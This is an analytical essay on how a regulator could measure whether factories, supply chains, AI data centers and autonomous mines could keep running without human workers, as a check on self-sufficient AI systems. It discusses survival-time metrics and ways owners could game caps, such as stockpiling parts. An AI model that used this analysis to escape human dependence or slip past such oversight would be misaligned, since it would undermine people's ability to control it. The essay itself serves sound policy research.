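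How much this matters depends on what the law is trying to prevent. Under Cotra's definition, the warehouse is not self-sufficient, because it can't run indefinitely. But a government that wanted the warehouse to stop within 30 days couldn't rely on the transformer failing, since the chance of a failure in any given month is less than 1%.

Large facilities have many such parts. If a plant has 200 of them, each failing about once every ten years and each able to stop production, one will fail about every 18 days. Each repair would be too small to notice in the plant's averages, but without mechanics, one of these failures would probably stop the plant within weeks. There is still about a one in five chance that none of the parts would fail during a 30-day trial, which would make the plant look as if it needed no mechanics.

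A regulator could reduce this problem by asking for a list of every job that people do at the plant, with how often they do it, how long it takes and what stops if nobody does it. Freeing one stuck robot would be among the most frequent jobs and replacing the transformer among the rarest, but far more of the plant would stop if nobody replaced the transformer.

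## Measuring self-sufficiency from one machine to a supply chain

Whether a factory counts as self-sufficient depends on whether an inspector assesses one robot, a fleet, a site, a company or a whole economy. A robot factory with no workers may still have to stop if workers elsewhere stop making chips for it. A list of the jobs people do at the factory would leave out its suppliers' workers.

### One fleet of robots inside five boundaries

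Suppose a company makes repair robots at a site that runs on its own solar panels. An inspector works out how long the robots could keep going, assuming that everything outside the boundary stops when people do. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Boundary | What it adds | What runs out first | Survival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | Nothing | Its gripper, which wears out | 7 days |
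| Fleet | 200 robots that repair each other, and a store of spare parts | Spare motors | 60 days |
| Site | A workshop that makes motors and other parts | Chips | 180 days |
| Company | A chip plant next door, with human technicians | Chips | 180 days |
| Economy | Every supplier, and every supplier's suppliers | Chips, as long as making them takes people | 180 days |

Buying the chip plant doesn't help the company, because the plant stops when its technicians leave. If the company automated the plant, and the plant held 60 days of purified chemicals, the robots could last 240 days. Each time another supplier began operating without people, some other input would become the limit, and if every supplier did so, there would be no limit.

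The inspector's assumption keeps the job manageable, but it gives the wrong answer when a supplier needs no people. The company could transfer its spare parts and half its robots to a second firm, which would then repair the other half under contract. The inspector would calculate that each of the company's remaining robots would last only a week. Under the definition of survival time, only the deliveries that need people stop, which avoids this mistake. But the inspector then has to check whether each delivery would continue without people, and do the same for each supplier's own suppliers.

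One robot is probably too small a unit for a law concerned with machines that copy themselves. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which it describes as a rough note, the research group Forethought expects that individual robots won't be able to copy themselves. A set of factories might be able to, with each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

### Closure and the last few percent

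Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a system produces. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, applies the idea to a factory on the moon. A 100-ton "seed" would land, spend a year setting itself up, and then make its own mass in new machinery every year from lunar soil and sunlight. Nobody built it, and the study team called its figures crude estimates meant to show that the idea could work.

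To check for closure, the team imagined taking the whole factory apart and asked whether it could make every piece, in sufficient quantity and fast enough. The factory would also need its own energy and control. If it made all its hardware but took instructions from Earth, its closure would still be incomplete. The same would be true of a plant on Earth that stopped without its remote supervisors.

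If the factory can't make ball bearings, its designers can add a machine that makes them, but that machine may contain other parts the factory can't make. If each part requires an average of one or more new parts, the list of parts never ends. If the average is below one, the list ends but may be very long. At an average of 0.9, a factory that started with 1,000 kinds of part would end up with 10,000. Freitas and Gilbreath found no theoretical barrier to complete closure, since the human economy already makes all its own machines, but the smallest machine economy that could support itself was unknown.

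Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated closure of 90 to 96%, but for particular kinds of production, not for a factory that copies itself. The team called the remainder "vitamin parts" because a system needs them only in small amounts but can't do without them. They might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

At 96% closure by mass, each imported tonne supports 25 tonnes of machinery, since 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25. This ratio is very useful to someone paying to launch rockets but much less useful to a regulator, because the other 24 tonnes would be incomplete without the imported one. Mass is also a poor guide to importance, since chips weigh very little. A factory could raise its closure from 90% to 96% by making its own floor slabs and still need exactly the same foreign chips.

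The final few percent of closure may also be the most expensive. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to extract the chemical elements it needed. It could get past 90% closure with 2 to 14 tonnes of soil per tonne of product. Complete closure took 45 tonnes for a design using 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 tonnes for one using the 84 elements in American industry. An owner who can buy the missing elements cheaply would have little reason to go that far. Many highly automated systems may therefore stay dependent on imports to save money, though that protection would disappear if imports became expensive or the owner stopped caring about cost.

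Electronics also come last in a later plan. In *Import AI 480*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark describes a 2016 paper from NASA's Kennedy Space Center on starting an industry on the moon with 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment. The first machines would be crude, and each generation would make better ones. From the third generation, the industry would make the robots' structural parts, but their cameras, computers, motors and sensors would still come from Earth. The industry would not make all its electronics until the sixth generation. For most of that period, an inspector who judged the robots' independence by what they were mostly made of would overestimate it.

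A statute that used closure would also have to specify what the system makes parts for. In a paper on the same lunar factory, Freitas and Zachary (1981) distinguish replication, in which a machine makes a complete copy of itself, from repair, which keeps the machine going without adding to its mass, numbers or complexity. A plant that could make every part that wears out within 20 years, but not another furnace, couldn't replicate itself but could run for a long time without people.

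### Labor hidden in purchases

Staff numbers leave out dependence on suppliers. According to Freitas and Zachary, when FANUC announced its robot factory in 1980, it planned to produce about $70 million worth of output in the first year with 100 supervisory staff. That is about 1.4 people per million dollars, but it includes only FANUC's own staff.

Economists count the rest with input-output analysis, which tracks what every industry buys from every other. The human labor in one unit of each product, including labor at suppliers and their suppliers, is

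total labor = **l**(**I** − **A**)⁻¹

**A** is a table of the inputs each sector uses up. Each column is a buying sector, each row is a selling sector, and each entry gives the units of the row's product used up in making one unit of the column's product. **l** is a row of numbers giving the hours people work per unit of output in each sector. **I** is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The exponent −1 means the matrix inverse, which is the matrix counterpart of division. The result is a row with one total for each sector.

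Suppose an economy has only two sectors, robots and chips:

| | Per robot | Per unit of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Robots used up | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Chips used up | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hours of direct human work | 0 | 0.5 |

The top two rows are **A** = [[0.2, 0.1], [0.3, 0.2]], and the bottom row is **l** = (0, 0.5). Nobody works in the robot plant, but each robot uses 0.3 units of chips, which took 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 hours of human work to make. Making those chips, and the 0.2 robots that the plant also used up, took another 0.12 units of chips, or 0.06 hours. The next step back in the supply chain adds about 0.02 hours, and each step before that adds less.

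The inverse adds up all the rounds at once:

(**I** − **A**)⁻¹ ≈ [[1.31, 0.16], [0.49, 1.31]]

One finished robot takes 0.49 units of chips in total. Each unit takes half an hour of direct human labor, so the robot embodies about 0.25 hours of labor, even though no one works in its factory. A unit of chips embodies about 0.66 hours.

Governments publish real versions of these figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix* shows how many jobs $1 million of production in one industry generates, directly and indirectly, across all American industries. The bureau took the tables down in February 2026 because of errors in the underlying data, and plans to publish corrected ones. The Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy* gives 16.5 indirect jobs and about two direct jobs per $1 million of demand for durable goods.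 Its indirect figure includes jobs that depend on workers spending their wages, so it overstates the number of people in the supply chain.

Real tables also count purchases that a plant without people wouldn't need. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from a series of posts on the growth of an automated economy, notes that a mining company buys lunches for its workers, offices for managers and trucks with cabs for drivers. It could stop buying all of these if it replaced its workers with robots. A regulator who used current tables to predict which plants could run alone would therefore overestimate how dependent the plants were.

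The formula also has the same weakness as counting operators' minutes at the warehouse. If the chip plant cut its labor by 90%, each robot would embody only 0.025 hours of human work, but the robot plant would stop just as soon if the remaining technicians were essential and they left.

### Survival time is a minimum

To find out how soon a plant would stop, a regulator needs to know what would run out first. If a plant has a stock *S* of some input and uses *u* of it per day, the input lasts *S*/*u* days. Survival time is the smallest of these ratios among the essential inputs that need people:

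survival time = min(*S*/*u*)

Maintenance fits the same formula. At the solvent plant, the stock is the filter's remaining capacity and the rate of use is how fast it clogs, so a freshly cleaned filter lasts five days.

At the robot company's site, the inspector's figures might have come from the first three rows of this table. On a second visit, the inspector finds that the robots' joints also need a special grease, which a small firm with human workers makes:

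| Input | Stock | Use per day | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 900 tonnes | 3 tonnes | 300 days |
| Magnets | 24,000 | 100 | 240 days |
| Chips | 36,000 | 200 | 180 days |
| Grease | 45 kilograms | 5 kilograms | 9 days |

Counting the grease lowers the average supply from 240 days to about 182, but it lowers the survival time from 180 days to nine. The minimum is the right measure because the plant can't use extra steel to make up for missing grease. If the company bought more steel as its grease ran down, the average could rise while the plant got closer to stopping.

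The same property makes survival time easy to get wrong. An inspector who overlooks one essential input may overestimate survival time by months. Under a cap, a company would want a low estimate, and might insist that the grease was essential although ordinary oil would work almost as well. The inspector would have to check whether the machines stopped without the grease.

The rate of use also depends on what the machines are doing. If the lunar seed of 100 tons, which makes its own mass every year, imported 4% of the mass of everything it built, it would need 4 tons of imports in its first year of production, 8 in the second, 16 in the third and 32 in the fourth. A stockpile of 60 tons would last four years, by which time the factory would weigh 1,600 tons. Doubling the stockpile to 120 tons wouldn't quite make it last a fifth year.

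Suppose the factory stays at 100 tons and only replaces the tenth of its mass that wears out each year. It would need 0.4 tons of imports a year, so the same 60 tons would last 150 years if the parts didn't deteriorate in storage and wore out no faster than the rest of the factory. A limit based on normal production therefore might not cover a plant that could cut production to make its stock last. A regulator worried about that should base the limit on the lowest rate at which the plant could use imports and still maintain itself, and also limit stocks of small parts that are hard to make.

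### How fast an economy without workers might grow

If closure became complete, machines could build more machines without waiting for people. Forethought divides the growth that might follow from AI into three stages:

| Stage | Who does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labor | Mostly people, with instructions from AI | A one-time rise in output of about ten times |
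| Fully autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | A first doubling of robot numbers in roughly a year, possibly a few |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines | Eventual doublings in days or weeks |

The tenfold rise combines guesses that AI could make manual workers about twice as productive and organizations about three times as productive, and that people leaving office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Output could grow this much in the first stage while every factory still depended on people, so a rule based on whether factories depend on people would not restrict any of that growth.

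For the second stage, Forethought assumes today's robots and machines but abundant AI labor to control them. One method is to compare what American factories produce in a year with the value of their equipment, which suggests a doubling in about two years before adjustments for better management and longer hours. The other is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. If it did $240,000 of work a year and cost $100,000 to make, that would take five months. Forethought raises this to between one and two years because robots would also have to build new factories, then lowers it again because AI would replace the people who plan and manage the work. The estimates for nanotechnology are weaker because they rely on how fast fruit flies and rats reproduce.

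Binder (2026), who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate in the AI Frontiers article *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Using American input-output tables for 402 industries in 2017, he finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years when construction delays are included.

His method adds equipment to the recipe table. In the simplest version, the growth rate *g* is the one at which

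**x** = **Ax** + **Dx** + *g***Bx**

where **x** is the output of every industry, **A** is the table of inputs they use up, **D** is the output needed to replace worn equipment, and **B** is the equipment each industry holds per unit of yearly output. Suppose there were only one industry. It uses up half its output as inputs, spends a tenth on replacing worn machines, and holds machines worth 0.6 years of output. The remaining 0.4 can go into new machines, so *g* = 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 a year, and output doubles in about a year.

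*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the technical version of the estimate, gives doubling times from nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the machines run. For these figures, Binder assumes that robots can do all the work, that a robot body costs $30,000, that mines need twice as much equipment per unit of output as they do now, and that new buildings take an average of six months to become useful. He also assumes that the economy reinvests everything. If it reinvested only half, he estimates a doubling every 20 months. The estimate is conservative in one respect, because he assumes no new technology beyond what automation requires.

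But full automation is the assumption that is most important for a law to test. Binder argues that it wouldn't matter much if a few tasks still required people. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This is a reasonable point about growth, if those workers could learn the job, but the economy would not be self-sufficient, since production would still stop if they all left.

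Industry tables can also hide a vitamin part, because they measure inputs in dollars and an input that costs little can look unimportant even if nothing works without it. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* thought advanced chips might hold growth back, and another singled out the lithography machines that print them. Binder replied that chips were too small a share of the equipment to be a bottleneck, but conceded he hadn't looked at this in detail and that the problem might be hidden within a larger sector.

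An automated economy would also depend at first on the existing economy, in which people still work. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models it as growing from the existing economy's investment. Regulators would probably have some years to watch human jobs disappear from the supply chain, though fewer than past industrial change would suggest.

### How many people, and which ones

Cotra's definition of a self-sufficient AI population leaves no role for people, but she guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. In her conversation with Lee, she asks whether that number might fall to thousands, with millions of robots doing most of the work and people doing the rest, as in highly automated factories now.

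Lee doesn't think so, because he expects many small jobs that robots can't finish, such as replacing a fiber-optic cable on a telephone pole or crawling under a building to connect one. These jobs are too scattered for one group of workers to live near all of them. If the economy needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Lee is unsure of the total and suggests millions, or even tens or hundreds of millions.

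Some of the gap may exist because Lee and Cotra are counting different things. Lee has in mind a modern civilization, with its huge range of products, while Cotra asks what an AI population of reasonable size would need. Such a population could do without toys, restaurants and most clothing. But as Collier objected, it is hard to say which suppliers it could do without, and Lee's mine might be essential.

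Cotra and Lee also differ over skill. The people in Cotra's scenario could be unskilled workers directed by AI. Lee thinks such workers could keep a society going a decade or more before robots replaced them, but he doubts that the AI would have all the information needed to direct them. He suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. This is because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

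This is tacit knowledge, and it would make those workers much harder to replace than you would expect from the hours they work. It also weakens Binder's argument about the one task in 20, since a former accountant couldn't quickly take over a chip technician's job.

In her conversation with Lee, Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on this kind of work, because chip plants can't keep up with demand. She adds that AI might become good enough at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee agrees that companies will try, but he suspects that they have already automated most routine work in the plants. He thinks people are there mainly to fix machines.

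The evidence doesn't settle this. Nobody in the debate has a count of the people involved. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain, recording what people and robots do at each step and how many people could disappear without affecting the AIs. A regulator would need the same map, which should also show how long a newcomer would take to learn each job.

However, tacit knowledge is only a temporary protection. If a chip company recorded its technicians' work to train AI, it would be removing that protection, even without dismissing anyone. The number of workers and the plant's survival time might not change until the company started using the AI.

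### Whether one owner can answer for a supply chain

A law needs someone to hold responsible, but a supply chain usually has no single owner. Globaia's online atlas of AI's physical supply chain covers 109 stages in 15 countries. A hundred companies could each automate one stage and pass an inspection, since each would still depend on the others. Together they might be able to operate without people, even though no single company would have decided to end human involvement.

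If the final manufacturer were responsible for the whole supply chain, the regulator would have a company to hold liable, but that company might not have the right information. A robot company can count its own chips, but it can't easily find out whether the firm that purifies chemicals for its chip supplier has replaced its last technician with a machine, and it can't compel a foreign firm to answer. It would also be unfair to penalize the robot company because the chemical firm had automated.

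The law could instead make each owner responsible for what it controls. An owner would have to treat all its sites and subsidiaries as one facility, limit its stocks of essential parts, and tell the regulator which deliveries it couldn't do without. Suppliers would report when they no longer needed people. The regulator would combine the reports to calculate survival time for the chain, because no company could do so alone.

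Ownership may become more concentrated if AI companies take over parts of their supply chain that were slow to automate, as Cotra suggests they could in Planned Obsolescence. That would make it easier to find a responsible owner, but it would also put more of a self-sufficient system under one company's control. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* notes a reason to keep buying from others, which is that a robot maker that makes everything itself has to bear all the manufacturing overhead.

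Because a supply chain's survival time is that of its shortest-lived link, a government wouldn't have to keep people in every link. One would be enough if every chain needed it, nobody could stockpile much of its product, and no substitute existed. Globaia counts 32 stages at which one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply, and these would be natural places to look. Chipmaking is an obvious candidate, but chips are small and keep well, so the rule would need strict limits on stocks. It would also fail if another country allowed a chip plant without people. The government that hosted the chosen link would gain considerable power over everyone else's factories.

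## The human work that AI data centers still need

Keeping human workers in chip plants would limit how fast AI systems could multiply, but the chips already in data centers would keep working for years. A data center would stop sooner if it lost the people who maintain its electricity, cooling and network. Data centers employ fewer of these people than the size of the buildings suggests, and much of their work can wait for weeks or months.

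### What would fail first

The table lists the work in rough order of how soon a site would stop without it. The times are estimates and assume the electricity grid keeps working. "Optics" are the small devices that turn electrical signals into light for fiber-optic cables.

| Work | If nobody did it | How soon the site could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and fault response | A leak spreads, or a tripped breaker stays off | Hours to months, depending on when the first serious fault occurs |
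| Power equipment and fuel | Batteries, switches and generators fail one by one | Days after a grid failure, otherwise months or years |
| Cooling and water treatment | Pumps fail, filters clog and coolant degrades | Months or years, or sooner with few spare pumps |
| Replacing servers, optics and cables | Computing capacity shrinks | Years |
| Construction and hardware renewal | The site ages and can't grow | Many years |
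| Security | Anyone can walk in | Not directly |

Estimates of how long a data center could run without people make a big assumption if they count on grid power, because people run the grid. Under a strict calculation, most sites would last only until their batteries and generator fuel ran out after the grid failed. A site with its own gas turbines doesn't need the grid, but it does need turbine operators and a gas supply.

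Power is also the leading cause of damaging outages when staff are present. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked operators what caused their most recent damaging outage, and 56% of the 85 who answered blamed power. The Uptime Institute, which studies and advises the industry, also looked at what had failed in power-related outages. The most common answer, at 39%, was the uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that carries the load until the generators start. Transfer switches, which move the load from the grid to the generators, came next at 34%, followed by generators at 28%. A site without people would depend on all three when the grid failed.

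Operators guard against failures with spare equipment. In the same survey, 44% said they usually install twice the power equipment they need, and another 40% install one extra unit. But a spare is much less useful if nobody repairs the unit it replaces. For example, a cooling system might have five pumps and need four, with each pump failing about once every five years. If a technician fixes a broken pump within a day, two pumps will be out together about once in 450 years. If nobody fixes anything, the system will fail after two years and three months on average. Even then, the chance that it fails in the first 30 days is less than 1%.

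Cooling doesn't always need a steady supply of water. Microsoft (2025) says its Wisconsin data centers will mostly use a closed loop, in which the same water keeps circulating past the chips. A smaller fraction of the servers will use evaporative cooling, and only when the temperature is above 85°F, which is less than 5% of the year. This greatly reduces the need to supply water, but someone still has to maintain the pumps and fix leaks.

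Monitoring equipment is the easiest data center work to automate. Donnellan and colleagues found that 71% of operators would trust a properly trained AI system to analyze sensor data or prioritize alarms. Only 31% would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits, and 16% would let it reconfigure mechanical and electrical equipment. These answers measure trust, not technical ability, so an operator could let AI run the control room by changing a policy.

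### How many people work at a large AI site

Microsoft (2026) reports nearly 550 full-time employees on site at its first Fairwater facility, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. That figure may include contractors, because an earlier forecast of about 500 jobs counted "full-time employees and contractors". Microsoft expects about 800 when a second facility next door is fully operational. An older planning document reported by BizTimes split 460 jobs into 330 on the first shift and 130 on the second, which suggests that much of the work could wait for the day shift.

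Job figures for the data center site in Abilene, Texas, the first in OpenAI's Stargate project, range from 57 to more than 1,000. According to Advisor Perspectives (2025), 57 was only a guaranteed minimum, and the developer, Crusoe, expected more than 100 full-time jobs, including technicians and turbine operators. A journalist interviewed by Texas Standard put the number of permanent jobs at about 300. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026) gives the highest figure, which is typically more than a thousand people per site once operations begin and grow. Pitcock is an executive at Oracle, which has a campus in Abilene, and companies have good reason to give towns high job figures.

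Construction workers greatly outnumber the permanent staff. Nearly 10,000 worked on the first Mount Pleasant facility over two years, and more than 8,000 had worked at Abilene by March 2026. They matter for growth, but an inspector who counted everyone on a campus still expanding would badly overestimate how many people keep the finished halls running.

Contractors and suppliers cause the opposite problem. Microsoft's *Local benefits of AI infrastructure in Wisconsin* projects that the state's data centers will eventually support 5,970 ongoing jobs, with 1,850 in-house and the rest at direct and indirect suppliers. This is an economic projection, so it doesn't show how many of those suppliers a data center needs.

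None of these figures separates the workers a site needs from the rest of its staff. Microsoft's list of operations jobs, for example, includes campus managers and people who run training as well as mechanical and electrical engineers.

### Hardware faults and automatic recovery

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 language model, gives an unusually detailed record of hardware faults during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, about once every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Only three interruptions needed significant manual intervention, and software handled the rest.

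The three interventions seem to refer to the training job, not to the building. Software can drop a faulty server and restart the job on a healthy one, but it can't replace a dead memory chip. Someone presumably repaired or replaced many of the faulty servers later, without that work counting as an intervention. A facility could therefore report almost no manual interventions while its technicians were busy every day, or while it was using up its spare servers.

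Newer data from Meta show the same pattern at twice the size. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3 if each server held eight GPUs. Faulty GPU memory was the largest cause of interruptions, at 22.9%. Software removed many of the faulty servers and cleared other faults by rebooting.

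The hardest faults gave wrong answers without stopping anything. Engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. This is skilled human work, but much of it is reading data on a screen. Meta has already automated part of the search for other kinds of fault. In a trial with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures that made jobs hang, its software identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

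Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first link failure within half an hour. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure of any kind every 30 minutes in a cluster that size, while Salpekar and colleagues give 18 minutes.

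In ordinary large-scale training, one such failure stops every GPU in the job. Meta's new method divides the GPUs into groups and restarts only the group with the fault. At about 100,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%, even though the hardware failed just as often.

### If nobody replaced the chips

Suppose that 9% of a site's AI chips fail permanently each year and nobody replaces them. After *t* years, the share still working is 0.91^*t*. It falls to 90% when

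*t* = ln 0.9 / ln 0.91 ≈ 1.1 years

The 9% figure is roughly what the Llama 3 data imply if every fault had permanently destroyed a different GPU. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 30.1% of the interruptions to GPU failures and 17.2% to GPU memory, which together would come to about 8% of the GPUs per year. Meta's own total for all GPU issues is 58.7% of the interruptions, which would be about 10% of the GPUs per year.

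Other sources give very different rates. The GPU and memory faults in Meta's 32,000-GPU job come to about 3.3% of its GPUs per year, again assuming eight to a server. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. IBM's figure covers hardware in general, so it isn't strictly comparable.

| Assumed permanent failures | 90% left after | Half left after |
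|---|---|---|
| 3.3% a year | 3.1 years | 21 years |
| 9% a year | 1.1 years | 7.3 years |
| 2% a month | 5 months | 2.9 years |
| 5% a month | 2 months | 1.1 years |

For any given failure rate, these times are upper limits on how long the site could keep that much computing power, since the cooling or power supply could fail first and shut down a hall full of working chips. The longest times are also unrealistic because chips wear out, so the failure rate wouldn't stay constant for 21 years.

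But the failure rates may be too high, because many logged faults aren't permanent. *Leto* (2026) separates faults that need a hardware reset, repair or replacement from those where training can restart on the same machines. Across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes resolved 73%. These shares differ so much that a regulator can't work out the number of dead chips from a company's fault log without asking how each fault was resolved.

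A data center that has lost a tenth of its chips can still keep running. Operators can reorganize training jobs to use fewer GPUs, and an AI company serving customers could run fewer copies of its model. Data center operators replace servers after about 41 months on average, according to Donnellan and colleagues, but they do so largely because newer servers perform better, and the old ones would often still work.

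### Microsoft's sealed data center

Microsoft ran a small data center for two years with nobody inside. In spring 2018, researchers on its Project Natick experiment lowered a sealed steel vessel 117 feet to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. The vessel was about the size of a shipping container, 12.2 meters long and 2.8 meters in diameter according to Data Center Knowledge. It held 864 servers in 12 racks and drew 240 kilowatts. Its heat exchangers were similar to those in submarines, and its electricity came from shore, according to Fortune (2020).

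Microsoft raised the vessel on July 9, 2020. Microsoft reports on its project site that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. One possible reason is that the team had filled the vessel with dry nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen. PC Gamer's *Microsoft threw a datacenter into the ocean and it worked out splendidly* mentions another, that no engineers were there to bump into cables and components.

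If AI chips in a sealed hall also failed at one-eighth the usual rate, the 9% in the example would fall to about 1.1%, and 90% of the chips would still be working after about nine years. Natick isn't enough evidence that they would, because its racks drew about 20 kilowatts each, while some data centers now have racks above 100 kilowatts, and the one-eighth figure comes from Microsoft itself.

Natick shows that a data center can run for two years without technicians, even if they would be useful. Its manager, Ben Cutler, told Microsoft that he had an economic model of how many servers he could afford to lose, and that losses were well below that number. A company could do the same on land by installing extra servers and leaving broken ones in place. The vessel still depended on people for electricity and a network connection, so the two years count as unattended running time and are little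 evidence of its survival time.

### What robots do in data centers in 2026

Gartner (2021), a market research firm, forecast that half of cloud data centers would use robots with AI by 2025, with server upgrades and maintenance among their main jobs. The clearest recent evidence comes from Meta, where robots still do maintenance only in trials. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarizes reporting by WIRED, which interviewed current and former workers.

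Meta has routinely used two kinds of robot at several sites, one to move heavy server racks and another to track inventory, but neither repairs anything. The inventory robots can have trouble with corners and cables, and their grayscale cameras don't show whether an indicator light is green or red. Workers sometimes have to carry robots from one building to another.

The trials involve jobs that technicians do now. In Altoona, Iowa, Meta has been testing a pair of two-armed robots on network cables since June 2025, but they are slower than people and work under supervision. It is also testing an arm that switches servers off and on, and machines in Ohio that pull out components and push them back in. One worker told WIRED that a successful cable robot could eventually take over up to 80% of the work in some roles. But Meta has acknowledged internally that robots aren't ready for the dense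 cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are among the machines AI companies most want.

Helen Oleynikova, who runs the robotics company Exclaim, told WIRED there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution". She may compete with the firms involved, but her view fits what the workers described.

Vendors' plans are more ambitious. Humanoid Guide's *Hyperscale Data plans OPR-R2 humanoid robot deployment* reports that the company Hyperscale Data intends to put 143 humanoids in a Michigan data center, with the first 30 in production. This is evidence of an order, but it doesn't show what the robots can repair.

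Construction robots are further along because they can repeat one task in an area closed to other people. At a solar site that will help power Hyperion, Meta's largest data center project, ten 72-ton machines drive nearly 1,000 steel beams into the ground each day, according to eWeek's *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*. The head of the company that makes the machines gave this account, but an inspector could easily check it by counting beams.

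### Tasks that show a data center needs people

The best markers of dependence are physical repairs that robots don't yet do and that the site needs to avoid eventually stopping. Repairs to batteries, transfer switches and generators meet this description better than anything else on the list. An inspector can watch these repairs, and the workers who do them are hard to replace. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 53% of operators had trouble finding qualified candidates for open jobs, and 38% reported a shortage of electrical skills. A regulator could also use pump and coolant leak repairs as markers. Fuel deliveries are easy to check, but they matter only at sites that burn fuel from a tank.

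Replacing and recabling servers is a weaker marker, because Natick ran for two years without it and a large site could lose many chips before it stopped running. This work is still worth tracking as an early warning, because companies are testing robots on it. A site that needs construction workers can't grow without people, which matters for Cotra's definition but doesn't affect how long the existing building would last.

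Guards and managers are poor markers of a data center's physical autonomy because the machines would run without them. Engineers who diagnose faults remotely are also poor markers because AI could replace them without anyone noticing. Total headcount is even worse because it combines all these groups.

Even the good markers wouldn't guarantee that a data center stopped within 30 days. A well-built site with spare pumps and a working grid might easily last that long untouched, so a law with a 30-day limit would have to rely mainly on the site's electricity supply. A limit of several years would make the repairs matter much more, but it would also let the machines run without people for most of that time.

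## Remote-operated autonomous mines in Western Australia

Mining companies in Western Australia run haul trucks, drills and bulldozers with nobody in the cab, and the state has had a code of practice for them since 2015. The code is useful to a drafter because it covers a fleet of heavy machines, the site they work on and the people who look after them. But the state's rules exist to stop machines from injuring people. They encourage companies to keep people away from the machines, and they don't rank mines by how long they could run without people.

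### Driverless trucks and the people around them

A haul truck carries rock from a loading machine to a crusher or a waste dump. In a driverless mine, it uses a positioning system to follow a route on a digital map and uses sensors to avoid collisions. A wireless network connects it to a control room, where people can order it to start, stop or change speed. The control room may be at the mine or in Perth, the state capital, about 1,000 kilometers or more from the Pilbara's iron ore mines.

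The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), reports that large companies had run pilot projects for several years and were introducing driverless loaders, trucks, drills and dozers into production. The department thought the benefits were most obvious in bulk mining, where work is continuous and large-scale. It expected the mining of geologically complex ore to be harder to automate.

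Mines with driverless trucks still need people for many other jobs. Workers bring fuel and water, recover trucks that break down, and load explosives. Mechanics must calibrate and test a repaired truck before it returns to driverless work. Surveyors keep the digital map accurate, because a truck with an outdated map could drive somewhere dangerous. The department's list of risks includes failing to update survey plans and showing an intersection on the digital map that has not been built.

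The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), a newer code on mine traffic in general, covers this work in more detail. It says maintenance vans are "invariably required to attend breakdowns in operational areas", and that the temporary roads to loading and dumping points last a few weeks at most, so a mine has to keep building new ones.

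Suppose a mine has 40 driverless trucks, and each stops about once every 20 hours with a problem that only a controller in Perth can clear. With other invented figures, the mine might depend on people like this:

| Work | Where people do it | How long hauling could continue without it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising the trucks | Perth | Half the trucks stop within 14 hours |
| Refueling | Mine | 1 day |
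| Drilling and blasting | Mine | 10 days, until the broken rock runs out |
| Building temporary roads | Mine | 3 weeks |
| Servicing and repairing trucks | Mine | 2 months |
| Cooking and cleaning for the workers | Mine | No limit |

The people who could stop the hauling soonest aren't at the mine. If better software cleared the trucks' problems, the next limit would be fuel. Adding a refueling robot would then raise the survival time to ten days. The cabs are empty now and would stay empty after both changes, so an inspector who looked only at the cabs would miss the difference in survival time.

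### Which rules apply now

According to Engineering News' *WA introduces world's first code of practice for autonomous mining*, the 2015 code took 18 months to develop. Mine operators and equipment manufacturers wrote it with the department. In September 2014 they held a workshop with the committee drafting ISO 17757, a safety standard for autonomous earth-moving machines, to keep the two documents consistent.

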